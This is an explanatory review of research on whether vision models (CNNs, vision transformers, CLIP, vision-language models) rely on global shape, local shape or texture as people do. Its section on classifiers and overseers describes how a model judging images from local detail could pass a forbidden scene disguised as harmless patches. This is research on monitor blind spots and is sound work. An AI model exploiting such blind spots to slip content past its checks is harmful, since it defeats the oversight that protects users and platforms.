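# Do vision models perceive global shape as people do, and does safety depend on it?

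## How people and vision models take in an image

Object recognition, or identifying what object an image shows, takes people a fraction of a second. Vision models, computer programs that learn from large collections of pictures, have also done it well since the early 2010s, though they don't necessarily use the same information. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) illustrated the difference with a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used vision model from 2015, classified it as an Indian elephant.

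Vision models may use the overall shape of an object, as people do, or they may rely on its surface and small parts. The difference may matter in practice because companies use vision models to screen images for forbidden content and to check what other AI systems do. One proposal is that models used for these tasks should see as people do.

### Texture, local shape and configural shape

Texture is a pattern whose statistics are the same across a region. Patches of elephant skin look much alike, as do patches of fur or brickwork. Objects can also form a texture if there are enough of them. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture packed with bottles as a texture, although a single bottle is not one.

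Local shape means the contours of an object's parts, visible within a small window of the image. A cat's pointed ear is an example.

Configural shape, also called global shape, is the way an object's parts are arranged into a whole. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) isolates it by using an image generator to produce sixteen square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both animals consist of the same patches, so a viewer can tell them apart only by how the patches are arranged.

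In everyday use, "shape" covers both of the last two notions, as it does in some of the research. Geirhos and colleagues defined object shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, which includes the cat's ears as well as the layout of its body. A model that answered "cat" to their picture might have used either.

### What people go by when they name things

Much of the evidence that people name objects by shape comes from young children. *Shape, Action, Symbolic Play, and Words* (Smith and Pereira, 2009) describes the best-known experiment, which Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published in 1988. The experimenters showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar wooden object and said, "This is a dax." They then held up other objects that matched the first in shape, size or texture, and asked whether each one was a dax. The children said yes to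 objects of the same shape, even one a hundred times as large, and no to objects of a different shape.

Children seem to learn to name objects by shape as they build their vocabulary. Smith and Pereira report that children of 12 to 18 months do not attend to shape systematically when they name things, but increasingly do so between 18 and 30 months. Over 70% of the nouns that a typical two-year-old knows refer to things of similar shape, so shape is a useful guide to naming. In a training study, 17-month-olds played once a week for seven weeks with pairs of objects that had the same made-up name and shape but differed in everything else. By the ninth week they extended new names to new objects by shape, and they were learning object names outside the laboratory faster than children in the control groups. The preference therefore depends partly on what children practise, and a learner with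 a different history might not develop it.

The strength of the effect varies considerably with the objects, wording and procedure, and Abdelrahim and Frank (2024) examined this variation in a meta-analysis, *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*. The standard task is also a poor test of configural shape. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the toys have very simple shapes and the right answer is an exact match, so a child can succeed without working out how an object's parts relate to one another.

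Geirhos and colleagues tested how well adults and networks recognize objects in images without texture. They showed people each picture for 300 milliseconds and asked them to choose among sixteen categories, then gave the same pictures to four networks built between 2012 and 2015: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. People and networks were both nearly perfect on ordinary photographs. People did much better than the networks on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings. These results are good evidence about people but weaker evidence about the networks, which had learned only from photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar style of picture, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged.

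Shape is the main cue people use, but not the only one. They can recognize a dog from the nose sticking out of a blanket, an example from Smith and Pereira. They also group separate elements into objects by regularities such as closeness and similarity, known as the Gestalt principles. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) reviews these principles.

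### Where distant parts of a picture can meet

To recognize an arrangement, a model has to combine information from parts of the image that are far apart. The three main designs do this at different stages.

A convolutional network (CNN), such as ResNet-50, builds up its answer by applying filters to small neighbourhoods. The image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A filter, often just three positions wide, slides across the grid and computes a weighted sum at each stop, producing a map of where a simple pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer applies new filters to those maps, so each of its units draws on a slightly larger region of the image, and this repeats through dozens of layers. ResNet-50 then averages its last maps over all positions and converts the averages into a score for each category.

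The region of the input that can affect a unit in a convolutional neural network (CNN) is called the unit's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) worked out how large these fields are in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, and the code library that accompanies their article, *receptive field*, lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50. The usual input is only 224 pixels wide, so in theory the late units cover the whole image. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence within the field approaches a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the field has a real effect. A CNN can therefore combine information from distant parts of an image, but only weakly and in its late layers. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) identifies the local wiring of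 CNNs as one thing that can push a network towards texture.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. An image of $H \times W$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels, so a 224-pixel square gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The model turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. At the start of training these position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

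The exchange itself is an operation called self-attention. From each patch's vector the model computes three more: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all patches and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

Here $D_h$ is the number of entries in each query vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the numbers in a workable range. The patch's new content is the weighted average of all the values, $Av$. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and the original models had 12 to 32 layers. An extra vector called the class token, which belongs to no patch, is processed with the patches in every layer, and the model computes its answer from that token's final state.

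Opposite corners of a picture can thus affect each other in the very first layer of a ViT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in trained models, some heads in the lowest layers spread their weights over most of the image, while others concentrate them on nearby areas. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared ViTs and ResNets of that period. In the ResNets, the effective region grew gradually with depth. In the ViTs, it was larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through. But local information was still useful. The largest ViTs learned to keep some early heads local only when they trained on a collection of about 300 million images. When they trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, the standard research collection, they did not learn this and performed much worse.

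A vision-language model (VLM) connects an image encoder, usually a ViT, to a language model. The encoder turns a picture into numbers, and a small network converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the user's question as one sequence and writes a reply. Both the encoder and the language model's attention layers can combine information from distant parts of the picture. Some designs cut a large picture into tiles and encode each separately, often alongside a shrunken copy of the whole. When a shape spans several tiles, its parts can be combined only in the encoding of the shrunken copy or in the language model. This describes openly documented VLMs; the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish full designs.

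When a VLM gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the encoder lost the shape or the language model failed to use what the encoder passed on.

### What the models learn from

Architecture settles which information can meet. Training settles which information the model comes to rely on.

The oldest of the common training methods uses labelled images. The model assigns probabilities to the possible labels for a photograph, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct label more probable. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories. The model can learn to use any cue that predicts the label, such as an animal's outline or its fur.

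Self-supervised training replaces labels with a task made from the image itself. A masked autoencoder hides most of the image's patches and learns to fill in the missing pixels. Meta's DINOv2 learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image, using the outputs of a slowly changing copy of the network as targets.

CLIP, from OpenAI, and SigLIP, from Google, are trained on pictures with captions. In each, an image encoder and a text encoder are trained together so that a picture's vector lies near that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP is trained to match a picture to the right caption in a batch, whereas SigLIP is trained to classify each pairing of picture and caption separately. Many VLMs use image encoders from this family.

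### Why small windows can be enough

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, studied how much of a picture a model needs to name what is in it by building networks that cannot relate distant parts. They took ResNet-50 and replaced many of its three-by-three filters with filters that cover a single position, so that each unit draws on a window of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels square. The resulting network, called a BagNet, computes the evidence for every category in each window and averages it over all windows. The position of a window doesn't affect the average, so five loose wheels are stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

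BagNets nonetheless do well on ordinary photographs. The table gives their top-5 and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. An answer counts as correct for top-5 if the right category is among the model's five highest-ranked, and for top-1 only if it is ranked first. The top-1 figures for BagNets come from Doshi and colleagues, and all the others come from Geirhos and colleagues.

| Network | Window (pixels) | Top-5 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
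|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3% | 55.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | unrestricted | 92.9% | 76.1% |

A 9-pixel window covers about one six-hundredth of a 224-pixel image, and a 33-pixel window about 2% of it. (Brendel and Bethge report a slightly higher top-5 figure for the larger window, 87.6%.) The smallest BagNet trails ResNet-50 by 35 points in top-1 accuracy, compared with 23 in top-5, so local detail is better for narrowing the options to a few candidates than for identifying the right one.

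Because each window contributes separately to the classification, Brendel and Bethge could check which windows determined it. The network recognized flamingos by their beaks, which are a local shape, not a texture. It often identified the tench, a large fish, correctly from human fingers against a greenish background. This clue was reliable, though unrelated to what a tench looks like, because anglers often pose for photos holding their catch.

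BagNets show that a model can classify ImageNet images accurately without using configural shape. Whether unrestricted networks also ignore it is a separate question, and Brendel and Bethge's evidence on it was mixed. When they scrambled pictures to keep local patterns but destroy the layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. VGG-16 also treated image parts more than about 30 pixels apart as nearly independent evidence, but deeper and more accurate networks of the time combined distant parts more. All of these networks are CNNs from before 2019, so the results are not evidence about today's models.

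### Classifiers, overseers and the safety claim

A content classifier is a model that decides whether an image breaks a content rule. Platforms run it on images that users upload or that an image generator has just produced. It scores each image for each kind of forbidden material, such as nudity or gore, and if a score is above some threshold, the platform blocks the image or sends it to a human reviewer. Some classifiers are an image encoder with a small decision layer on top, while others are VLMs that are given the rule in writing.

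An overseer does the broader job of checking images, or the work of other AI systems, on people's behalf. It might compare screenshots of an AI agent's computer session with the agent's instructions and raise an alarm if the two do not match.

Content classifiers and overseers look at images so that a person doesn't have to, and the safety claim is that they could miss something a person would see. Suppose the overall arrangement of a picture shows a forbidden scene, but every small region looks like harmless foliage or brickwork. A person would notice the scene, but a model that works from local detail would let it through. The proposed remedy is to train classifiers and overseers for human-aligned perception, meaning agreement with people about what an image shows.

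The claim holds only if current models, and not just the CNNs of the 2010s, miss configural shapes that people see, and miss them in images that matter to a classifier or an overseer. Training models to agree with people must also fix this better than simpler measures would, such as checking a blurred copy of each image. The extent of the agreement matters too, because people overlook things and fall for illusions. An overseer that learned these errors along with people's strengths would miss the same things as the people who rely on it.

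## Texture bias: which cue wins when shape and texture disagree

Ordinary photographs rarely show whether a model relies on shape or texture, because both cues lead to the same answer. A cat, for example, has a cat's outline and a cat's fur. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures in which the cues conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin, and counted how often people and networks answered according to each cue. A model that mostly answers according to texture has a texture bias.

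### The cue-conflict experiment

The mixed pictures came from two sets of originals. One held 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The other held 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Geirhos and colleagues kept only originals that all four of their networks classified correctly. Otherwise a network might have missed a cue in a mixed picture because it could not recognize that cue even in the original.

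They mixed the two sets using style transfer. This technique adjusts an image little by little until a trained CNN's responses to it have the same layout as those to the object photograph and the same overall statistics as those to the texture. They made five images for each pairing of an object category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. The scores exclude the 80 images whose object and texture categories were the same, because the cues in those images don't conflict.

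Ten people classified the whole set. In each trial they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds and then saw the picture, apparently for 200 milliseconds (the paper's main text gives 300, but only the appendix's figure of 200 fits the stated length of a trial). A mask of random noise followed for 200 milliseconds to limit feedback from later to earlier stages of human vision, because the networks have no such feedback. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue. Participants were asked to click on the category they saw and told that "there is no right or wrong answer". The full study comprised nine experiments, with 97 observers and 48,560 trials.

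When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Two more groups of ten people saw the same pictures with different instructions. The group told to ignore texture answered almost exactly like the first group, which suggests that people use shape by default. The group told to ignore shape still often chose it.

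Geirhos and colleagues found texture bias beyond these four designs, in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on Open Images, another large photo collection, instead of ImageNet. When they made the conflicting images by filling an object's silhouette with a texture instead of using style transfer, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced, while people still went by shape.

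### How the score works

These percentages are shape-bias scores. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that name the shape and $n_t$ the number that name the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Shape bias is calculated without the answers that match neither shape nor texture. Suppose a model gives 1,280 answers, of which 200 match the shape, 600 match the texture and 480 match neither. Its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600) = 25%, although only 15.6% of all its answers (200 of 1,280) match the shape.

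Real networks' outputs match neither cue about as often as this imaginary one's. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 classified 11.7% of the pictures by shape and 48.4% by texture, a shape bias of 19.5%. Its outputs for the remaining 40% matched neither.

Scores for the same design also vary from one study to the next. AlexNet scored 42.9% in the original experiment but 28.2% in Hermann and colleagues' standard version, so a gap of a few points between models from different studies is weak evidence that the models differ.

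### Why ImageNet networks go by texture

The design of AlexNet and ResNet-50 doesn't prevent them from using shape, so something in ordinary ImageNet training must lead them to texture. To test whether CNNs find shape hard to learn, Hermann and colleagues trained both networks directly on conflict images, with shape as the correct answer in some runs and texture in others. The cleanest of their three image sets used large letters made of small copies of another letter, a device the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter than the small ones.

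Data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training images to add variety, had the biggest influence. The standard method cuts out a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece may lose most of an animal's outline but still contain plenty of fur. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in the three other networks they tried.

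Colour changes, blur and added noise also raised the score, and the effects accumulated. Each row of the table adds one change to the ResNet-50 training used in the row above.

| Change to training | Shape bias | Shapes named | Textures named | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
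| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The architecture stayed the same throughout, yet the network went from mostly texture to mostly shape. It also named more than three times as many shapes, so the score did not rise merely because the network had become worse at textures. The price was 5.5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. (Training on images repainted in the style of random artworks, Geirhos and colleagues' own remedy, raised ResNet-50's score to 81%.)

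The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated, and its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a network trained on labels. Most of the difference came from texture. Its answers matched the texture in 29.8% of the pictures, against 48.2% for the label-trained network, while they matched the shape in 14.2%, against 13.5%. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that matches differently altered copies of the same image, had a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's score better than its objective does.

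Architecture had a small effect as well. Replacing every convolution in ResNet-50 with self-attention changed the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. But the self-attention covered only seven by seven positions at a time, so the experiment did not test the image-wide attention used in a ViT. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%, no better as a group than the others.

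Even texture-biased networks retained considerable information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze two trained networks and fitted a simple classifier to the output of their last convolutional layers. The classifier identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6% when it used AlexNet's output. It identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9% when it used ResNet-50's. Guessing would give 6.25%. Shape was harder to recover from later layers. A network can therefore label a cat with elephant texture "elephant" even though its inner layers contain enough information to identify the cat.

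### From transformers to image generators

Even early ViTs scored higher on shape bias than the older CNNs. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* and *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, both reported this in 2021. The second paper compared 52 models with people and found that none matched the human score.

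Some of the highest scores in that comparison came from CNNs with adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to fool the network. Networks with stronger adversarial training had a higher shape bias. But the same networks became worse at handling random noise and other large changes, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. A model can therefore prefer shape as people do without tolerating distorted images as people do.

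CLIP training also raised shape bias. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared ViTs with ConvNeXt, a newer CNN design. The ViTs had higher shape bias under both supervised and CLIP training, but the gap nearly disappeared with CLIP. The highest score for a CLIP ViT there was 46.4%. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports 60% for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a larger, openly available CLIP ViT.

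Model size doesn't explain the differences in shape bias among CLIP models. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) reports a shape bias of 54% for a larger model and 63% for a smaller one trained on the same data. Further training on ImageNet shifted CLIP models back towards texture, and larger input images during that training shifted them further. But the effect depends on how the further training is done. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models kept their shape bias when this training still matched pictures with text.

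Google's ViT-22B, a ViT with 22 billion adjustable weights, came much closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, the 2023 paper that introduced it, concludes that it is more aligned with people on shape and texture than existing models. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* gives its shape bias as 87% and suggests that model size may be important. The CLIP results make it doubtful that this holds generally, and ViT-22B alone cannot settle the question because its training also differed from that of the CLIP models.

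Imagen, a Google model that generates images from text, has the highest score. In 2023, Priyank Jaini and colleagues turned it into a classifier by checking which label best helped it restore a noisy copy of a picture. Wolff and colleagues cite its shape bias as 99%, compared with 96% for people, but attribute this largely to a preparatory step that shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) again found that generative models have a much stronger shape bias than traditional CNNs, with large differences between object categories.

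Preferring shape over texture is separate from perceiving texture as people do. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) studied texture perception by comparing one CNN with three ViTs on pictures of textures alone. The ViTs' internal responses predicted how well people recognized the textures better than the CNN's did.

### Vision-language models and the effect of prompts

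*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) gave VLMs from 2023 and early 2024 the same test as a multiple-choice question, asking which of the 16 categories best described each conflict image. It also had the models write short captions. Most of the VLMs scored somewhat above CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder many of them used, but all scored far below people. The table compares some of their multiple-choice scores with those of earlier models.

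| Observer | Kind | Shape bias | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 95.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | CNN, 2015 | 22.1% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ViT with caption training, 2021 | about 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | ViT, 2023 | 87% | *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* |
| Imagen | Image generator, 2022 | 99% | Wolff and colleagues |
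| GPT-4V (preview) | VLM, 2023 | 47.9% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | VLM, 2023 | 64.1% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | VLM, 2024 | 68.3% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | VLM, 2023 | 73.8% | Gavrikov and colleagues |

The VLMs were also much better than the old CNNs at recognizing anything in these pictures. InternVL-Chat 1.1 named one of the two cues in 89% of them. It named the shape in about 61% (89% multiplied by its shape bias), compared with 12% for Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50. GPT-4V, which had an unusually low shape bias, refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, but the score excludes refusals. A larger language model did not reliably increase the preference for shape.

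The language model nevertheless affects which cue wins. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven VLMs with their encoders and found that the VLM's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points lower than the encoder's to 7.4 points higher. In the three VLMs whose probabilities they examined, a single answer received nearly all the probability. For one of these, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture only 17.7% of the time.

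Users can try to change a VLM's preference through the prompt, without retraining. Gavrikov and colleagues asked the models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture", then had a language model search for more effective wordings. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, which had a shape bias of 68% with a neutral prompt, the prompts they found moved it as low as 49% and as high as 72%, further toward texture than toward shape. How often the model named one of the two cues changed little. The search used the same images as the final test, so the prompts may work less well on new ones. Instructions only partly change people's preference too. In the 2018 experiment, the group told to ignore shape still chose it about 70% of the time.

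These models are now old. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested more recent, openly available VLMs, including models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5 families, on seven cue conflicts, but not on shape against texture. The closest conflict combines the coarse pattern of one object with the fine detail of another. People went by the coarse pattern 79.5% of the time, but no model did so more than 61.0% of the time, and the Gemma 4 models favoured the detail. This suggests that current VLMs still give fine detail more weight than people do. The test doesn't measure texture bias directly, because sharp contours are also fine detail.

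In the newer models, prompts to describe the left or right half of a picture worked almost perfectly, but prompts to use the coarse pattern raised the share of answers that followed it to at most 67.5% in the four models tested. Simple classifiers could identify the left and right objects from the models' internal responses with near-perfect accuracy, but were less accurate for the coarse and fine ones. A prompt may therefore fail because the information the language model needs is hard to extract from what it receives.

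### Preference under conflict

A shape bias of 25% means that when a model named either the shape or the texture of these artificial pictures, it named the texture three times out of four. The score measures the model's preference when the two cues conflict, not how many shapes it can recognize. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. The score also depends on the background, since Doshi and colleagues could raise it by removing the background's texture.

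A high score is also weak evidence that a model uses configural shape, since it could get one from local contours such as the cat's ears. In most photographs that a content classifier receives, shape and texture indicate the same object, so a texture-biased model may still classify them correctly.

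## Preference, reliance and sensitivity: why the measures disagree

A low shape bias doesn't show that a model would fail without texture, or that it can't recognize shapes. Researchers test for these separately, and the same network can do badly on one test and well on another.

Preference is which cue a model follows when cues conflict. Reliance is how much accuracy the model loses when one cue is removed from the image. Sensitivity is how well it recognizes objects from one cue alone. A model that could identify zebras equally well by outline or stripes would be sensitive to both cues but rely on neither, because it could lose either one and still answer correctly. Its preference would show only in an image where the two conflict, such as a bottle with zebra stripes. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes the same distinction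 between preference and reliance.

### Objections to the cue-conflict pictures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued that the pictures in the original experiment favoured texture-based answers from networks and shape-based answers from people.

Their main complaint is that the "texture" in these pictures also contains colour and pieces of shape. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues took the texture from pictures packed with many copies of the object, and style transfer carried over some of the contours. A network that answers "chair" to a boat with chair texture may therefore have used the contours of chairs. Kim and colleagues found evidence of this mixing when they compared the accuracy of CNNs and ViTs, category by category, on cue-conflict pictures, silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the "shape" cue was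 correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that this cue consists mostly of local contours. Accuracy on the "texture" cue was also correlated with accuracy on the shape images.

Style transfer also fills the background with texture, while the shape occupies only part of the picture. CNNs combine evidence from all positions, so texture can influence the answer from a larger area. In the control with filled silhouettes, texture covered only the object and the networks' texture bias was weaker, which supports this objection. Geirhos and colleagues considered that control harder to interpret because its pictures separate shape and texture less clearly.

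The last objection is that people answered by clicking icons that looked like silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. This can't explain much of the result, because even the group told to ignore shape usually chose it. The icons would have had to outweigh an explicit instruction.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by suppressing one kind of information at a time. They took 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and chose mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Each photograph had five versions:

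- the original;
- global shape suppressed, by cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces;
- local shape suppressed, by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid;
- texture suppressed, with a filter that smooths fine variation but keeps strong edges;
- colour suppressed, by turning the picture grey.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. Participants then chose from an alphabetical grid of category names instead of icons, or clicked "not clear". The models classified the same images. The table shows relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals.

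| Observer | No global shape | No local shape | No texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training (CNN, 2015) | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, 2021 training recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (CNN, 2023) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (CNN, 2019) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
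| MobileNetV3 (CNN, 2019) | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT (2020) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT (2021) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. A newer training recipe, with more varied image alterations and a longer schedule, raised ResNet-50's 28% to 62%. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had elaborate training but kept less than a quarter of their accuracy without local shape. The ViT did about as well as the retrained ResNet-50, and the CLIP model came closest to people. All of these models date from before 2025.

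Telling sixteen broad categories apart is an easy test. When ResNet-50 had to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore matters more when a model must tell similar things apart than when the categories are broad, but local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 categories. The network relied unusually little on local shape for some categories, including corn, zebras and stone walls.

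### What shuffling removes

Shuffling patches does not isolate local shape. In a 224-pixel picture, each piece of the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the largest BagNet's window, so a beak or an eye can fit inside one piece and survive intact. The shuffle destroys contours that run across several pieces and scrambles the object's overall arrangement even more thoroughly than the 3 × 3 version does. ResNet-50's drop to 28% therefore reflects the combined loss of medium-sized parts and overall arrangement.

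The 3 × 3 shuffle is just as hard to interpret. People kept 97% of their accuracy, presumably because a piece a third as wide as the picture often shows a whole head or wheel. So people could name these photographs from large parts, but they may still use configural shape when they need it.

Shuffling also adds straight seams to the picture. To test whether the seams alone lower models' accuracy, Burgert and colleagues drew the same seams on the unshuffled originals. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with seams alone and 7% after a real shuffle. ConvNeXt V2 kept 91% and 35%, so the seams caused little of its loss. But the retrained ResNet-50 kept 55% and 34%, so the seams alone produced about two thirds of its loss. The seams also interrupt some contours, so their effect isn't purely due to the extra lines. People did not take this control test, and some of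 their advantage may come from being able to ignore a grid.

The shape test also removes more of its cue than the texture test does. By the study's image measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape signal, whereas the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal. A network could lose more accuracy in the shape test for that reason alone. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue without eliminating it, but their ranking of local shape above texture depends on how much each cue was reduced.

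The results also depend on the scoring rule, which counted a model's answer as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above 50%. When the highest-scoring category was taken as the answer instead, ConvNeXt V2 kept 75% of its accuracy without local shape, almost the same as people's 76%, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 36%. Older CNNs therefore still tolerate fine shuffling much worse than people do, but the gap between people and the newer CNN largely disappears.

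### Medical and satellite images

Suppression can be used even on images for which a cue conflict would make little sense. *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI "Sees" Images*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where most of the team works, explains that the project began as an attempt to compare models trained on everyday photographs with models trained on satellite images.

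Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and remote-sensing images, meaning pictures of the ground from above. Because the collections had different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and performance on the original images gives 1:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

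Models for everyday photographs lost the most performance from shuffling. Medical models relied on colour, which helps to identify skin conditions and stained tissue, although the results varied between collections and chest X-rays have no colour. Remote-sensing models relied most on texture, and removing it reduced their performance in all five collections. Many of their categories, such as farmland and housing, are repeating patterns with no characteristic outline.

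Pretraining on ImageNet moved the remote-sensing models somewhat towards shape, but the overall pattern remained. Reliance thus depends on the images and the task as well as the network, and a satellite model that relies on texture may be using the best available evidence. For the same reason, a model's profile on ImageNet is a poor guide to how it would handle the images a content classifier receives.

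### Testing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity instead. Because shape bias is a ratio, their two hypothetical models both score 80%, although one names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures and the other names 80% and 20%. A network's score can also rise just because it has become worse at textures.

They also object to the short list of permitted answers. An ImageNet network ranks 1,000 categories, but the cue-conflict test considers only those in its 16 groups. If a network ranks rabbit first and cat second, and rabbit isn't on the list, the test records "cat". With all categories allowed, the average accuracy of ImageNet-trained CNNs on cue-conflict pictures fell from 20% to 4% for shape and from 30% to 21% for texture, so their first choice was rarely the shape. The short list is still defensible for a comparison with people, who also had to choose from 16 options.

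The replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and appear as white contours on black. The other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, and appear as rearranged patches from the object's interior. The score uses the position $r_i$ of the correct category in the model's full ranking for each of $N$ images:

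$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

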